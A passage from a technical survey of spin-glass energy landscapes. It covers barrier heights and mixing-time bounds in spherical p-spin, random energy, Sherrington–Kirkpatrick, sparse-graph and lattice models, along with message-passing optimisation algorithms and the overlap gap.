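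The nearby minimum also changes the Hessian. At a critical point with overlap q, the eigenvalues still form the usual semicircle, which lies entirely above zero when the energy is below the threshold. But the nearby minimum can push one eigenvalue out of the semicircle, and its eigenvector points partly towards the minimum. If that eigenvalue is negative, the point is an index-1 saddle whose downhill direction leads back to the minimum. Ros and colleagues count these saddles as barriers.

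Take a minimum at −1.6504. Pacco, Rosso and Ros (2025), in *Triplets of local minima in a high-dimensional random landscape*, tabulate the following values for it:

- The lowest neighbouring saddles have energy −1.6372 and overlap of about 0.7 with the minimum. The climb to them is 0.0132 per variable, about three quarters of the climb to the threshold at −1.6330.
- At −1.6334, just below the threshold, saddles exist at overlaps from 0.60 to 0.76. They are most numerous at the far end, where Σ is about 0.0012.
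- Below −1.6372 there are no critical points nearby. At −1.6376, for example, the closest ones have overlap 0.38, and they are minima.

So the lowest barrier is below the threshold, contrary to the counting argument. It is also much higher than the lowest saddles on the sphere, which have lower energy than the minimum but are far from it. Neither the counting argument nor the layer theorem accounts for this, because both depend only on the saddles' energies, not their positions.

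Ros and colleagues point out that the higher barriers are exponentially more numerous, which favours them at higher temperatures. For 10,000 variables, a rate of 0.0012 means a few hundred thousand saddles near −1.6334. But each is about 38 units of total energy higher than the lowest ones, which at β = 5 slows the crossing by a factor of e^190, far more than the number of these saddles can offset.

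The count finds saddles only where they are the most common kind of critical point at their energy and distance. It could therefore miss rarer saddles among more numerous minima, and some of these might be lower-energy exits.

### Getting out for good

Crossing the lowest neighbouring saddle does not necessarily let the search escape its original well. The next barrier may be higher, so the easiest path may be to fall back.

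A second quantity, the Franz–Parisi potential at zero temperature, gives a lower bound on the climb needed for a complete escape. It is the lowest energy of any configuration, critical or not, at a given overlap with the starting minimum. A path to an unrelated minimum has to pass through every overlap between 1 and 0, so it must reach at least the highest value of the potential in that range. This bound applies to a search for the global minimum because the ground state almost always has overlap near zero with a given local minimum.

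Ros and colleagues calculated the potential with the replica method, a standard but non-rigorous technique from physics. They found that the lowest configuration at the potential's peak is a critical point, so the formula for Σ also gives the height of the peak. The following table lists the numerical solutions of that formula for three starting minima at p = 3.

| Energy of the starting minimum | Lowest neighbouring saddle | Climb to that saddle | Least climb to reach an unrelated minimum | Climb to the threshold |
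|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.6570 (ground state) | −1.6381 | 0.0189 | 0.0196 | 0.0240 |
| −1.6504 | −1.6372 | 0.0132 | 0.0138 | 0.0174 |
| −1.6405 | −1.6354 | 0.0051 | 0.0054 | 0.0075 |

All energies and climbs are per variable. In each row, a complete escape requires a slightly larger climb than reaching the lowest neighbouring saddle, so at least one more climb must follow the first.

The table supports the conclusion of Choromanska and colleagues but corrects the barrier height. Escaping even a minimum well above −E₁ requires an extensive climb, though it can be a fifth to a third smaller than the climb to the threshold. The climb grows as the search descends, so the search slows down more and more. A minimum at −1.6405 is fairly easy to leave, while one near the ground state requires almost four times the climb.

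The fourth column gives only lower bounds. There may be no path that stays at or below the potential's peak, because the lowest configurations at neighbouring overlaps need not be close to each other. Nobody has determined the lowest path between two unrelated minima. Ros and colleagues left open, among other questions, whether it stays below the threshold.

### From one jump to the next

A complete escape is probably a sequence of jumps, so its duration depends on whether each jump affects the next. In the simplest description, the trap model, a search always climbs to the same level and then falls into a new well chosen independently of the old one. The time it spends in a well depends only on that well's depth. If the level is the threshold, this model is close to the picture behind the 2015 argument.

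Ros notes that the trap model is correct for the random energy model, where the energies of different configurations are independent. The random energy model is the limit of the p-spin model as p grows. It is unclear how far the trap model applies at finite p, because each well is connected to only some of the others and its barriers may depend on its energy.

Pacco and colleagues tested the assumption that where the search goes next does not depend on where it has been. They counted the critical points that have given overlaps with both a deep minimum s₀ and a second point s₁ that the search might reach from s₀. If the surroundings of s₁ are like those of any other minimum at the same energy, the next jump should not depend on s₀.

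They found that this holds when the minima visited are low enough. The overlap between the third point and s₀ is then typically the product of the two successive overlaps. For example, if each jump leaves an overlap of 0.4 with the previous minimum, five jumps leave an overlap of 0.4⁵, or about 0.01, with the first one.

The memory remains at higher energies. For s₀ at energy −1.6504, it appears when the next two points both lie above −1.6372, the level of the lowest barrier around s₀, and the third is not too high compared with the second. Critical points then cluster, and s₁ has closer neighbours than a typical minimum of the same energy. Pacco and colleagues infer that after the system crosses a large barrier to leave the deep minimum, the barriers that follow are smaller. This resembles the avalanches that physicists see in simulations of some low-dimensional disordered systems, where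 one slow jump triggers several faster ones.

Their model assumes that a search jumps to the closest minimum at a given energy and that barriers grow with distance. They consider this reasonable because more distant minima require more rearrangement, but they did not calculate the barriers between the minima they counted.

Calculations of whole paths give a less clear picture. One approach starts the dynamics exactly at a neighbouring saddle and follows them down the far side. Pacco reports that the results suggest typical index-1 saddles matter early in the escape, when the search goes back and forth and often returns to its original minimum. This suggestion relies on an analogy with simulations of small systems whose spins are +1 or −1.

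In a 2021 calculation that Ros describes, Tommaso Rizzo fixed the ends of a path at two typical equilibrium configurations with overlap zero and computed the most likely path between them in a finite time. The energy along the path rose far above that of the low-index saddles. Ros suggests that this path may be the combined effect of many local jumps, in which case its height would not be the height of any single barrier. The path also connects equilibrium configurations at a positive temperature, whereas the table describes climbs from the bottoms of wells.

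### Proofs that relaxation takes exponential time

Gheissari and Jagannath proved that Langevin dynamics for the pure spherical model is exponentially slow at low temperature, which the barrier calculations above do not establish. For every p ≥ 3, there is a temperature below which the relaxation time lies between e^(c₁N) and e^(c₂N) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, with probability tending to 1 as N grows. At high enough temperature, the relaxation time stays bounded as N grows.

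At high temperature, the proof bounds the curvature of the energy everywhere on the sphere at once and shows that the curvature of the sphere outweighs it. At low temperature, the proof uses Subag's description of equilibrium, in which nearly all the probability is in narrow bands around the deepest minima. Moving between bands requires passing through regions of exponentially small probability.

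The constants c₁ and c₂ do not match, so the theorem does not give the actual rate. It also does not cover a range of intermediate temperatures. Gheissari and Jagannath expect the slow phase to begin where the fast one ends, at a temperature above the one where the structure of equilibrium changes. Their low-temperature proof depends on the structure of equilibrium below that temperature, so they do not expect it to extend up to the start of the slow phase.

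In September 2026 Badiei Khuzani related the exponent to the energy layers. His three theorems cover pure models with even p of at least 4, and mixtures of such degrees if the lowest energies of minima, index-1 saddles and index-2 saddles are distinct (E₀ > E₁ > E₂). For pure models, this condition follows from the layer theorem.

The first theorem takes the low-temperature limit at a fixed number of variables and then lets the number of variables grow. In this order, the relaxation time is at least about

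e^(βN(E₀ − E₁)).

The exponent comes from applying the Arrhenius law to the energy difference between the ground state and the lowest index-1 saddle. For p = 4, this difference is about 0.011 per variable.

The second theorem holds at a fixed temperature. Let e^(NF(β)) be the average of e^(−βH) over the sphere. In the proof, every path between the two groups of deep wells must reach an energy of at least about −E₁ per variable, where the weight e^(−βH) of a configuration is at most e^(βNE₁). The bottleneck therefore has probability at most about e^(−N(F(β) − βE₁)), and the relaxation time is at least about the inverse of that probability.

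This bound is weak at ordinary temperatures, because it compares a whole well with a pass of unlimited width. At low temperature, the search in a deep well occupies only a small volume, which lowers F(β) below βE₀. In a parabolic approximation, the reduction for p = 4 is about ½ log(βe) + 0.9. The exponent F(β) − βE₁ is then positive only when β is above roughly 400, so the second theorem gives no useful bound at β = 5.

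The third theorem corrects for the width of the passes. A lower bound on the relaxation time has to allow for every possible route, so Badiei Khuzani adds up the Eyring–Kramers crossing rates of all index-1 saddles in a range of energies starting at −E₁. Their number is exponentially large, and each rate includes the curvatures at its saddle. At low temperature, the sum gives an exponent larger than that of the second theorem by

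½ log(βe) + K − C/√β,

where K is a positive constant, equal to about 0.896 for p = 4. This gain nearly cancels the reduction caused by the small volume of the wells, so the exponent returns to about β(E₀ − E₁) when β is large. However, the proof does not give a value for C or for the inverse temperature at which the result begins to hold. It therefore improves on the second theorem for all sufficiently large β without establishing the improvement at any particular one.

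Badiei Khuzani also listed the critical points of p = 4 instances with 8, 10 and 12 variables and computed the sum over saddles directly. He presents this as a check of shape and trend, because these systems are far too small to test a growth rate.

All three theorems give lower bounds on the relaxation time, and no matching upper bound exists. The true exponent could be much larger, because the proofs use the lowest saddle anywhere on the sphere. The table suggests that it is larger for p = 3, where the lowest saddles typically found next to the ground state require a climb of 0.0189, more than four times E₀ − E₁.

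The symmetry of the model limits what the bounds imply for optimisation. For even p, changing the sign of every spin turns a configuration into a mirror image with the same energy. The proofs divide the deep wells into two mirror-image groups and show that probability passes between them exponentially slowly. But optimisation only requires finding a ground state, not its mirror image as well.

A search from a uniformly random start is equally likely to enter either group, so this slow exchange does not affect its energy. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the bounds extended to random starts, but Badiei Khuzani withdrew the claim. He describes bounding the time needed to descend from the threshold into the deep wells as a separate problem. For odd p there is no such symmetry, since the mirror image of a minimum is a maximum, so the slow process of Gheissari and Jagannath must be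 an exchange between different deep wells.

### An illustration with 1,000 variables

The different heights lead to very different times. Suppose a search of the 3-spin model with N = 1,000 and β = 5 starts in the ground state. Multiplying each climb by βN = 5,000 gives the exponent of the Arrhenius slowdown.

| Level the search must reach | Climb per variable | Slowdown | Time at one attempt per nanosecond |
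|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest index-1 saddle anywhere, −E₁ | 0.0041 | e^20.6 ≈ 9 × 10⁸ | about 1 second |
| Lowest saddle next to the ground state | 0.0189 | e^95 ≈ 10⁴¹ | about 10²⁵ years |
| Least level for reaching an unrelated minimum | 0.0196 | e^98 ≈ 10⁴² | about 10²⁶ years |
| Threshold, −E∞ | 0.0240 | e^120 ≈ 10⁵² | about 10³⁵ years |

The first row uses the same exponent as the 2026 theorem. That theorem covers only even p and takes the temperature to zero first, so for p = 3 at β = 5 the row is an illustration, not a proven bound. The levels are limits for large N, and with only 1,000 variables the gap in the first row is too small to appear. The other rows ignore the factor in front of the exponential.

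Despite these reservations, the comparison shows that the estimated crossing time depends strongly on the choice of saddle. A crossing that would take a second at the height in the first row would take far longer than the age of the universe at any of the other heights.

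## How barriers grow with size when the variables are plus or minus one

In the spherical 3-spin model, the energy barrier to leaving the ground state is about 0.02 per variable. When each variable is +1 or −1, how fast the barrier grows with size depends much more on the model. In one such model the barrier is more than 1 per variable. In another, theory predicts that the barriers between the lowest states grow only tenfold when the number of variables grows a thousandfold.

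### The random energy model

Bernard Derrida introduced the random energy model, the large-p limit of the p-spin model, in 1980. The energies of its 2^N configurations are independent Gaussian variables with variance N.

The average number of configurations with energy below −uN is about e^(N(log 2 − u²/2)). It falls below 1 at u = √(2 log 2) ≈ 1.177, so the ground state has energy near −1.177N. The N configurations one flip away from it have typical energies, and the lowest of these is only about −√(2N log N). For N = 1,000, the ground state is near −1,174 and its lowest neighbour is near −100, so any first flip out of the ground state raises the energy by more than 1,000.

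After that flip, the energy changes little compared with N along the rest of the path. Any other configuration can be reached by flipping the spins that differ in a fixed order. This path visits at most N configurations with independent energies, and the highest of them is at about +√(2N log N). The barrier is therefore 1.177N, with a correction that is negligible compared with N when N is large. With 100 variables the correction still matters and the climb is about 90, which at β = 5 slows the escape by a factor of e^450. In the spherical 3-spin model, the climb is 0.0189 per variable, which gives a factor of e^9.5 at the same size and β.

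A configuration is a local minimum if it has lower energy than all N of its neighbours, which has probability 1/(N + 1). With a thousand variables, there are therefore about 10²⁹⁸ local minima. Ben Arous and Jagannath write that the model's mixing time has long been understood in detail.

The ground state would be hard to find even without the barriers, because the energy of one configuration gives no information about the energy of any other. An algorithm that learns energies only by evaluating them must therefore check about half of the 2^N configurations on average.

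### Why barriers in the SK model should be lower

In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, flipping one spin changes the energy by an amount of order 1 instead of order N, so a high barrier can only build up over many flips. In the ground state, the share of spins whose flip raises the energy by less than x shrinks like x², so the smallest increase from any of the N flips is about 1/√N.

The overlap argument, which showed that barriers grow linearly with N in the spherical 3-spin model, also fails here because pairs of near-optimal configurations exist at every overlap. Barriers could still grow more slowly than N.

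Aspelmeier and Moore (2021), in *Free energy barriers in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, explain why physicists expect barriers to grow with N. In Parisi's theory, the low-temperature equilibrium consists of many pure states, which are groups of configurations that the dynamics explores as a unit. The total free energies of these states differ only by amounts of order 1. If the barriers between the states stayed finite as N grew, thermal noise would mix them, so they would not be separate states.

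Calculations from 1989 suggested that these barriers grow like N^(1/3), which would make the relaxation time about e^(N^(1/3)). If the constant in the exponent were 1, the time would be e^10 for a thousand spins and e^100 for a million.

The numerical support comes mostly from small systems. Sellke cites a 2009 calculation of the exact spectral gap for 6 to 20 spins, which agreed closely with the prediction. Over that range N^(1/3) rises only from 1.8 to 2.7, so the agreement is weak evidence about large N. Aspelmeier and Moore report that the most extensive recent simulations suggest an exponent below 1/3.

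### Barriers around individual states

A more direct test is to measure the barrier around one state at a time. In 1977 David Thouless, Philip Anderson and Robert Palmer derived equations for the average value mᵢ of each spin at a given temperature. The solutions of these TAP equations are the stationary points of a free energy that depends on the N averages. These solutions come in close pairs, each a minimum and a saddle of index 1. The barrier is the free energy of the saddle minus that of the minimum.

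Aspelmeier, Blythe and colleagues, in *Free energy landscapes, dynamics and the edge of chaos in mean-field models* (2006), looked for the lowest of these states. They solved the equations by repeated substitution, with a parameter that sets how far each step moves. When this parameter is close to the value at which the iteration becomes chaotic, the iteration rarely converges, but the solutions it finds have free energies close to the equilibrium value. At β = 20, with up to 3,200 spins, they found that the barrier is proportional to (f − f₀)^(−1/3), where f is the free energy per spin of the state and f₀ is the equilibrium value. For the lowest states, f − f₀ is of order 1/N, which gives a barrier of order N^(1/3).

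This evidence is weak. When Aspelmeier and colleagues rescaled the barrier heights to put all system sizes on one curve, the match was, in their words, "not very good", though it was consistent with an exponent of 1/3. The coefficient is also small, about 10⁻³. Taken literally, that makes the barrier 0.01 for a thousand spins, which is a fifth of the temperature. The barrier would not reach the temperature until N was about 125,000, so it would not trap systems of the sizes they studied.

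For most states the barrier shrinks as N grows. An earlier study of small systems had found that the average barrier over all TAP states falls roughly as N^(−0.26). Aspelmeier and Moore calculated how it behaves for large N. Near a minimum, they expand the free energy (multiplied by β) in the distance x towards the saddle:

F(x) − F(0) = N (a x²/2 + c x³/6)

The top of the barrier is at x = −2a/c, and its height is 2Na³/(3c²). The coefficient c stays of order 1, so how the height scales with N depends on a. Above a critical free energy f_c, where the vast majority of states lie, a is of order 1/N and the barrier falls as 1/N². At f_c itself, a is of order N^(−1/3) and the barrier is of order 1. For states below f_c, Aspelmeier and Moore have only scaling arguments, and growth like N^(1/3) is one of several possibilities.

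*A Landscape Analysis of Constraint Satisfaction Problems* concludes that all but the very lowest metastable states are "transparent to the dynamics". A search can therefore get close to the ground-state energy without crossing a large barrier, which is consistent with the fast approximate algorithms known for this model.

Beyond the saddle, the numerical solution often runs down to the point where every mᵢ is zero, in a region where the TAP equations are not valid. The saddle's height is therefore the barrier to leaving one minimum, and the barrier to reaching another deep state may be larger.

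### Gapped configurations

Sellke proved in 2025 that the cube-root law fails for the worst starting configuration. For some positive constants c and β*, the mixing time of Glauber dynamics at any inverse temperature β > β* is at least e^(cβN) with probability tending to 1 as N grows.

The proof uses gapped configurations like those McKenna and Wu counted, in which flipping any one spin raises the energy by at least γ, but it allows up to δN spins to be exceptions. Dandi, Gamarnik and Zdeborová showed that such configurations exist when γ is small enough, however small δ is. The ground state is not one of them when δ is small enough, because for a fixed fraction of its spins, flipping any one raises the energy by less than γ.

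Suppose that a search starts in a gapped configuration and flips a small fraction ρ of the spins. Taken one at a time, these flips would cost at least γρN in total. But the flipped spins also interact with each other, which can reduce the cost. For the most favourable choice of spins, the reduction is at most

4N √(ρ³ log(2e/ρ)).

The energy increase is proportional to ρ and the reduction to about ρ^(3/2), so the increase is larger when ρ is small. For such ρ, every configuration at distance ρN has higher energy than the gapped one, by an amount proportional to N.

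Sellke does not give a value for β*, but it can be estimated roughly. Take γ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.0001, with a negligible number of exceptions. The flips raise the energy by 0.00005N and the interactions lower it by at most 0.000013N, so the net increase is at least 0.000037N. About e^(0.00102N) configurations lie at this distance. When β is above about 28, their combined equilibrium weight is exponentially smaller than that of the gapped configuration alone. These configurations form a shell that a search starting inside must cross to get out, so the shell is then a bottleneck. The region inside holds at most half of the total probability, because flipping every spin gives a separate region of equal weight. The mixing time is therefore exponential.

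In this estimate, a system of 100,000 spins at β = 100 has a mixing time of at least about e^266. A fraction ρ of 20 spins would be far less than one spin, so the calculation on 6 to 20 spins could not have shown the effect.

### Worst starts and random starts

The theorem concerns the worst starting configuration, and gapped configurations are very rare. For γ = 0.5, the counting method of McKenna and Wu gives an average of about e^(0.06N) gapped configurations, out of e^(0.69N) configurations in all. Most of them have energies near −0.59 per spin, and in a typical large instance none is below about −0.74, while the ground state is at −0.763. At low temperature, gapped configurations therefore hold an exponentially small share of the equilibrium probability, and a search that starts from equilibrium almost never starts in one.

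A search is also unlikely to find a stable local optimum by chance. Huang and Sellke proved that, although exponentially many of these optima exist, algorithms whose output is a polynomial in the couplings find one with probability tending to zero, as long as the polynomial's degree grows more slowly than N. Their theorem does not cover Glauber dynamics run for a long time, but it suggests that a quench from a random start does not end at a stable local optimum.

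Sellke concludes that the cube-root law may still be right for random or equilibrium starts, but nobody has proved an upper or lower bound of that form. His theorem leaves the question open for random starts, which are the relevant ones for optimisation. It does show that restarting from a random configuration can be much better than waiting, since a search stuck in a gapped configuration stays well above the ground state.

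### Fast mixing above the critical temperature

The SK model has a phase transition at β = 1. Below it, two independent samples from equilibrium have overlap near zero, and physicists predicted in the early 1980s that Glauber dynamics would be fast throughout this range. Wang (2026), in *Optimal Mixing of Glauber Dynamics for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Model*, points out that small overlaps do not by themselves imply fast mixing. Proofs reached only β = 1/4 at first and then about 0.295. Several results in 2026 closed the gap:

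| Date | Range of β | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | below 1/2 | A polynomial-time sampler other than Glauber dynamics |
| August | below 1/2 | Glauber dynamics mixes in order N log N steps from every start |
| September | up to slightly above 1/2 | Glauber dynamics mixes in order N² steps |
| October | below 1 | Simulated annealing samples in polynomial time |
| October | below 1 | Glauber dynamics has a spectral gap that gives fast mixing from every start |

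The first result is from *Potential Hessian Ascent III* (Davies, Lee and colleagues, 2026), and the second is Wang's. Wang's proof requires the matrix of interactions to have norm below 1. For the SK model that norm is about 2β, so the proof works only for β below about 1/2. *Rank-1-perturbed trickledown theorems* (Boban, Li and Oveis Gharan, 2026) goes beyond 1/2 by averaging over the states of the other spins instead of assuming the worst case, but its theorem guarantees an extension of only 0.00005.

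Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Model up to Criticality*, covered the whole range with simulated annealing. They raise β from zero in steps of order 1/N and make order N log N flips at each step, for a total of order N² log N. The search starts near equilibrium at each new temperature because it was near equilibrium at the previous one.

An internal OpenAI model produced the last result, which was part of a large release accompanying OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* in October 2026. According to Du and colleagues, the proof first shows that the dynamics mixes quickly from good starts, then extends this to every start. The proof also gives a mixing time of N^(5/3 + o(1)) at β = 1, or roughly 100,000 steps for a thousand spins if the constant is 1.

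No one has proved whether Glauber dynamics mixes quickly or slowly for β between 1 and β*. Wang cites a result that no stable algorithm can sample from equilibrium when β is above 1, but that result does not rule out sampling with Glauber dynamics.

Fast mixing at high temperature helps only a little with minimisation. For β up to 1, the equilibrium energy is −β/2 per spin, so these results guarantee at best −0.5, about two thirds of the ground-state energy. Lower equilibrium energies require β above 1, where fast mixing is unproved or false.

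### Sparse random graphs

On a sparse graph, each spin interacts with only a few others. In *From simple to complex networks*, Burda, Krzywicki and colleagues computed exact barriers on such graphs and on the SK model, for up to about 30 spins. Each barrier separates two opposite ground states, which have the same energy because flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged.

Their program starts from one ground state and marks every configuration that single flips can reach without exceeding a given energy, called the lid. It raises the lid until the marked region reaches the opposite ground state. For 30 spins in the SK model, the region contained on average 2,940 of the roughly one billion configurations just before it reached that state.

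| Graph | Barrier exponent | Growth of the barrier when N grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Random, every spin with 4 links | 0.244 | 5-fold |
| Random, 4 links on average | 0.285 | 7-fold |
| SK model, every pair linked | 0.335 | 10-fold |
| Scale-free, a few spins with very many links | 0.363 | 12-fold |

Burda and colleagues estimate the systematic error at about 0.02, so the SK value agrees with 1/3, but the exponent for the graph with 4 links per spin does not. The last column extrapolates far beyond the data. An exponent of 0.335 raises the barrier by only 45% from 10 to 30 spins.

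They expected this barrier to be the largest in the system because every spin has to flip. They also found that nearly all configurations below the top of the barrier belong to one of the two flooded valleys, but this check did not cover higher energies. Gapped configurations in the SK model lie mostly about 0.17N above the ground state, far above a barrier of order N^(1/3) when N is large, and the energy barrier to leaving them is proportional to N. The exact measurements are therefore compatible with Sellke's theorem.

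Sparse graphs may also trap a search more firmly than these exponents suggest. Aspelmeier and Moore describe simulations of the Viana–Bray model, a spin glass on a sparse random graph, in which the system stayed near its initial state below the transition temperature. They could not tell whether the SK model would do the same, because simulating it at large N is too slow.

### Lattices

In a real magnet, atoms interact mainly with their neighbours. The Edwards–Anderson model places one spin at each site of a d-dimensional lattice with L sites per side, so N = L^d, and gives each neighbouring pair a random coupling.

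The barriers on such a lattice have a simple upper bound. From any starting configuration, a plane can sweep across the lattice while the spins behind it are set to their ground-state values. The energy of the swept part cannot end up much above its starting value, because the ground state is optimal there except for the effect of the couplings that cross the plane. The extra energy at any moment therefore comes only from these couplings, of which there are about L^(d−1). With Gaussian couplings of variance 1 in three dimensions, the energy rises by at most about 3.2L², plus a small amount for the partly swept plane. For a million spins, 3.2L² is 32,000, or 0.032 per spin, and the bound per spin shrinks as the lattice grows.

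So no configuration on a lattice of fixed dimension is separated from the ground state by a barrier proportional to N. The argument does not work for the SK model, where any division into two halves cuts N²/4 couplings, or for typical sparse random graphs, where such a division cuts a number of links proportional to N. A search on a three-dimensional lattice could still need a time exponential in N^(2/3), and choosing this path requires knowing the ground state.

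The droplet picture, which Daniel Fisher and David Huse developed in the 1980s, predicts how the barrier actually grows. It describes low-energy changes as flips of connected clusters of spins, called droplets. Flipping a droplet of width L raises the energy by an amount of order L^θ, and the barrier to the flip is of order L^ψ. The barrier is at least as high as the final energy increase, and a sweep like the one above shows that it is at most of order L^(d − 1), so ψ lies between θ and d − 1. In terms of the number of spins N, the barrier grows like N^(ψ/d).

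The value of ψ in three dimensions remains uncertain. *Free-Energy Barriers in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model* cites simulations of three- and four-dimensional lattices in which the growth of average barriers with N clearly deviated from the mean-field prediction. Those simulations inferred the barriers from how rarely two copies of the system have intermediate overlaps. This method measures free energy at a positive temperature, not the lowest path between two minima.

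On planar lattices, a polynomial-time algorithm computes the ground state exactly without moving from one configuration to the next, so barrier height does not affect how hard the ground state is to find.

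## Whether any fast algorithm can solve random instances

For random energies, the best known algorithms start at the centre of the sphere or cube and build a configuration outwards, instead of moving from one complete configuration to another. The energy never increases along the way. In the SK model, these algorithms get arbitrarily close to the ground-state energy. In the spherical p-spin model with p ≥ 3, they stop at the threshold energy, and a theorem shows that no algorithm in a broad class of stable algorithms can get lower.

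### Building a configuration from the centre

Eliran Subag's method for spherical models uses the energy inside the ball as well as on its surface, since a polynomial has a value everywhere. The search holds a point m. Let t be the squared length of m divided by N, so that t is 0 at the centre and 1 on the sphere. In the description by Auffinger and colleagues, with the sign reversed for minimisation, each step has three parts:

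1. Compute the Hessian at m and keep only the directions perpendicular to m.
2. Find the perpendicular direction v in which the energy curves downward most.
3. Move a distance √(Nδ) along v or −v, whichever does not start uphill.

By Pythagoras' theorem, every step raises t by exactly δ, so the search reaches the sphere after about 1/δ steps.

The energy it reaches follows from the semicircle law. Let Nξ(q) be the covariance between the energies of two configurations with overlap q, so that ξ(q) = q^p in the pure model. At a point with squared length Nt, the eigenvalues of the restricted Hessian form a semicircle centred at zero with radius 2√ξ″(t). The lowest curvature is therefore −2√ξ″(t), and a step of squared length Nδ along it changes the energy by −Nδ√ξ″(t). Adding up the steps and letting δ shrink gives the final energy per variable:

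−∫₀¹ √ξ″(t) dt.

This value is the model's algorithmic threshold. In the pure model, ξ″(t) = p(p − 1)t^(p−2), so the integral is √(p(p − 1)) × 2/p = 2√((p − 1)/p). This equals E∞, so Subag's method ends at the threshold energy, where low-temperature Langevin dynamics also ends.

This derivation applies the semicircle law at points m that the search chooses using the coefficients, although the law is for a point chosen independently of them. At any one point, the probability that the lower edge of the semicircle is noticeably too high is of order e^(−cN²). Covering the whole ball takes a number of small patches that is only exponential in N, so the law holds near every point at once, including those that the search visits.

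The number of steps does not have to grow with N. For p = 3, a hundred steps give a sum of 1.620 instead of 1.633.

How much of the optimum this amounts to depends on p:

| p | Threshold energy | Ground-state energy | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.633 | −1.657 | 98.5% |
| 10 | −1.897 | −2.135 | 89% |
| 100 | −1.990 | −2.731 | 73% |

For p = 3, a fast algorithm can therefore reach 98.5% of the ground-state energy, and only the last 1.5% can be hard to reach. As p grows, the threshold levels off at −2 while the ground-state energy keeps falling, roughly as −√(log p).

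In mixed models the same integral applies, and it sometimes equals the ground-state energy. Auffinger and colleagues show that this happens if ξ‴/(ξ″)^(3/2) never decreases between 0 and 1. For a model with a pairwise term and a degree-9 term, with shares a and 1 − a of the variance, this condition becomes a ≥ 27/28, or 96.4%. According to the physicists' calculation described earlier, gradient descent reaches the algorithmic threshold above this same pairwise share, so it should approach the ground-state energy there. At a pairwise share of 90%, the integral is 1.591, and gradient descent does not reach this limit.

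### Message passing for plus-or-minus-one variables

Montanari adapted this idea to the SK model in 2019 with an algorithm called incremental approximate message passing. It maintains a vector m with entries between −1 and 1. An entry of 0 means the spin is undecided, and ±1 means it is decided.

The algorithm repeatedly multiplies the matrix of couplings by a vector computed from earlier iterates, and each multiplication takes about N² operations. Because the matrix is the same every time, each product is correlated with the earlier ones. The algorithm subtracts a correction for this, the Onsager term, so that the entries of the products behave like Gaussian random numbers with a known covariance. These numbers drive a separate random walk for each entry of m. The final energy depends only on the statistics of one such walk, so one can design the walk by calculation. In Montanari's design,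 each step is perpendicular to m and raises its squared length by Nδ, and nearly every entry ends at −1 or 1.

The algorithm's design comes from a picture that physicists developed in the 1980s, in which the near-optimal configurations are the leaves of a tree. Each node is the average of the configurations below it and has squared length Nt for some t between 0 and 1, with the root at the centre. Going down a branch means moving outwards in perpendicular steps, as the algorithm does. It can reach a leaf if the tree branches at every t.

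Parisi's formula makes this condition exact. It gives the optimum as the minimum of a functional over non-decreasing functions γ(t), and the minimising γ increases exactly at the values of t that occur as overlaps between near-optimal configurations. Minimising the same functional over a larger class, which also includes functions that decrease, gives the energy that message passing reaches. If the minimiser in Parisi's formula is strictly increasing, the two minima are equal and the algorithm gets within any chosen fraction ε of the optimum. Previously, the standard convex relaxation guaranteed only about 83.4% of the optimum on the SK model.

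### Full replica symmetry breaking

Physicists call a model replica symmetric if nearly all pairs of equilibrium configurations have the same overlap. In full replica symmetry breaking, the possible overlaps fill an interval. Physicists predicted decades ago that the SK model has full replica symmetry breaking, but until 2026 the algorithm's guarantee depended on assuming this. Before then, the best result at zero temperature was that the set of overlaps is infinite.

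Lopatto proved the prediction at every temperature below the critical one by ruling out gaps in the set. His proof uses a function Γ(s), the mean square of the partially decided spin at stage s of the walk. At every s in the set, optimality requires that Γ(s) = s and that the slope of Γ is at most 1. Suppose the set had a gap from a to b. Since Γ rises from a to b over the gap, its average slope there would be exactly 1. Lopatto showed that on a gap the slope can only fall and then rise, so it is largest at one of the ends, where it is at most 1. The average must then be below 1, a contradiction.

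The largest overlap in the set at inverse temperature β is slightly less than 1, and Chen showed that the difference is between 1/β² and 2/β². Chen also showed that at zero temperature the minimising γ increases strictly on the whole interval from 0 to 1. The version of the algorithm that works directly at zero temperature requires this strict increase. Montanari's original version requires a different condition, which follows from Lopatto's theorem. A proof checker has verified Chen's main theorems, assuming seven standard results.

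### The price of accuracy

These guarantees left open how the amount of computation grows as ε shrinks. An earlier bound for Montanari's algorithm was N²ε^(−16) exp(Cε^(−4)), where C is a constant. If C were 1, the exponential factor at ε = 0.1 would be e^10,000.

Herman and colleagues reduced the running time to order N²/ε in November 2026. The random walk needs on the order of 1/ε² small steps, up to logarithms, because it becomes harder to follow as the spins approach ±1. Each step used to require its own multiplication by the coupling matrix. The new algorithm uses one multiplication for a group of consecutive steps, so it needs only about 1/ε multiplications. GPT-6.1 Sol, the language model the researchers worked with, proposed the grouping.

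The guarantee holds once N is larger than a constant times (1/ε²) log²(e/ε), with a further factor that depends on the allowed failure probability. For ε = 0.01, (1/ε²) log²(e/ε) is about 314,000, and an instance with that many spins has about 5 × 10¹⁰ couplings.

The proven guarantees do not extend to finding the exact ground state. At a fixed failure probability, the proven error per spin can shrink no faster than about log(N)/√N, or 0.015 for a million spins. Herman and colleagues cite physics calculations suggesting that the gap between the ground state and the next energy level is of order N^(−3/2) per spin, or 10⁻⁹ for a million spins.

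The ground state is also sensitive to the couplings. Changing the couplings to others that have a fixed correlation below 1 with the originals makes the new ground state nearly orthogonal to the old one, a property called disorder chaos. An algorithm whose output changes little when the couplings change little therefore cannot be exact. This does not rule out every fast algorithm, since a fast algorithm can be unstable.

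### The overlap gap and the algorithms it defeats

A model has an overlap gap below some energy if no two configurations below that energy have an overlap in a certain intermediate range. One can see the gap open by counting pairs of configurations. Take ±1 variables with p = 10, where the ground-state energy is near −1.177 per variable, and count pairs in which both configurations have energy below −u. Let the two configurations belong to two instances whose energy functions have correlation c, so that c = 1 means the same instance and c = 0 means independent ones. The number of pairs with overlap q then has an average that grows at a rate of

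log 2 + h(q) − u²/(1 + c q^p)

per variable. The first two terms count the pairs, with h(q) the entropy of two outcomes with probabilities (1 + q)/2 and (1 − q)/2. The last term is the cost of making both energies low. For u = 1.15 the rates are:

| Overlap q | Same instance (c = 1) | Independent instances (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| 0.3 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | −0.066 | −0.067 |
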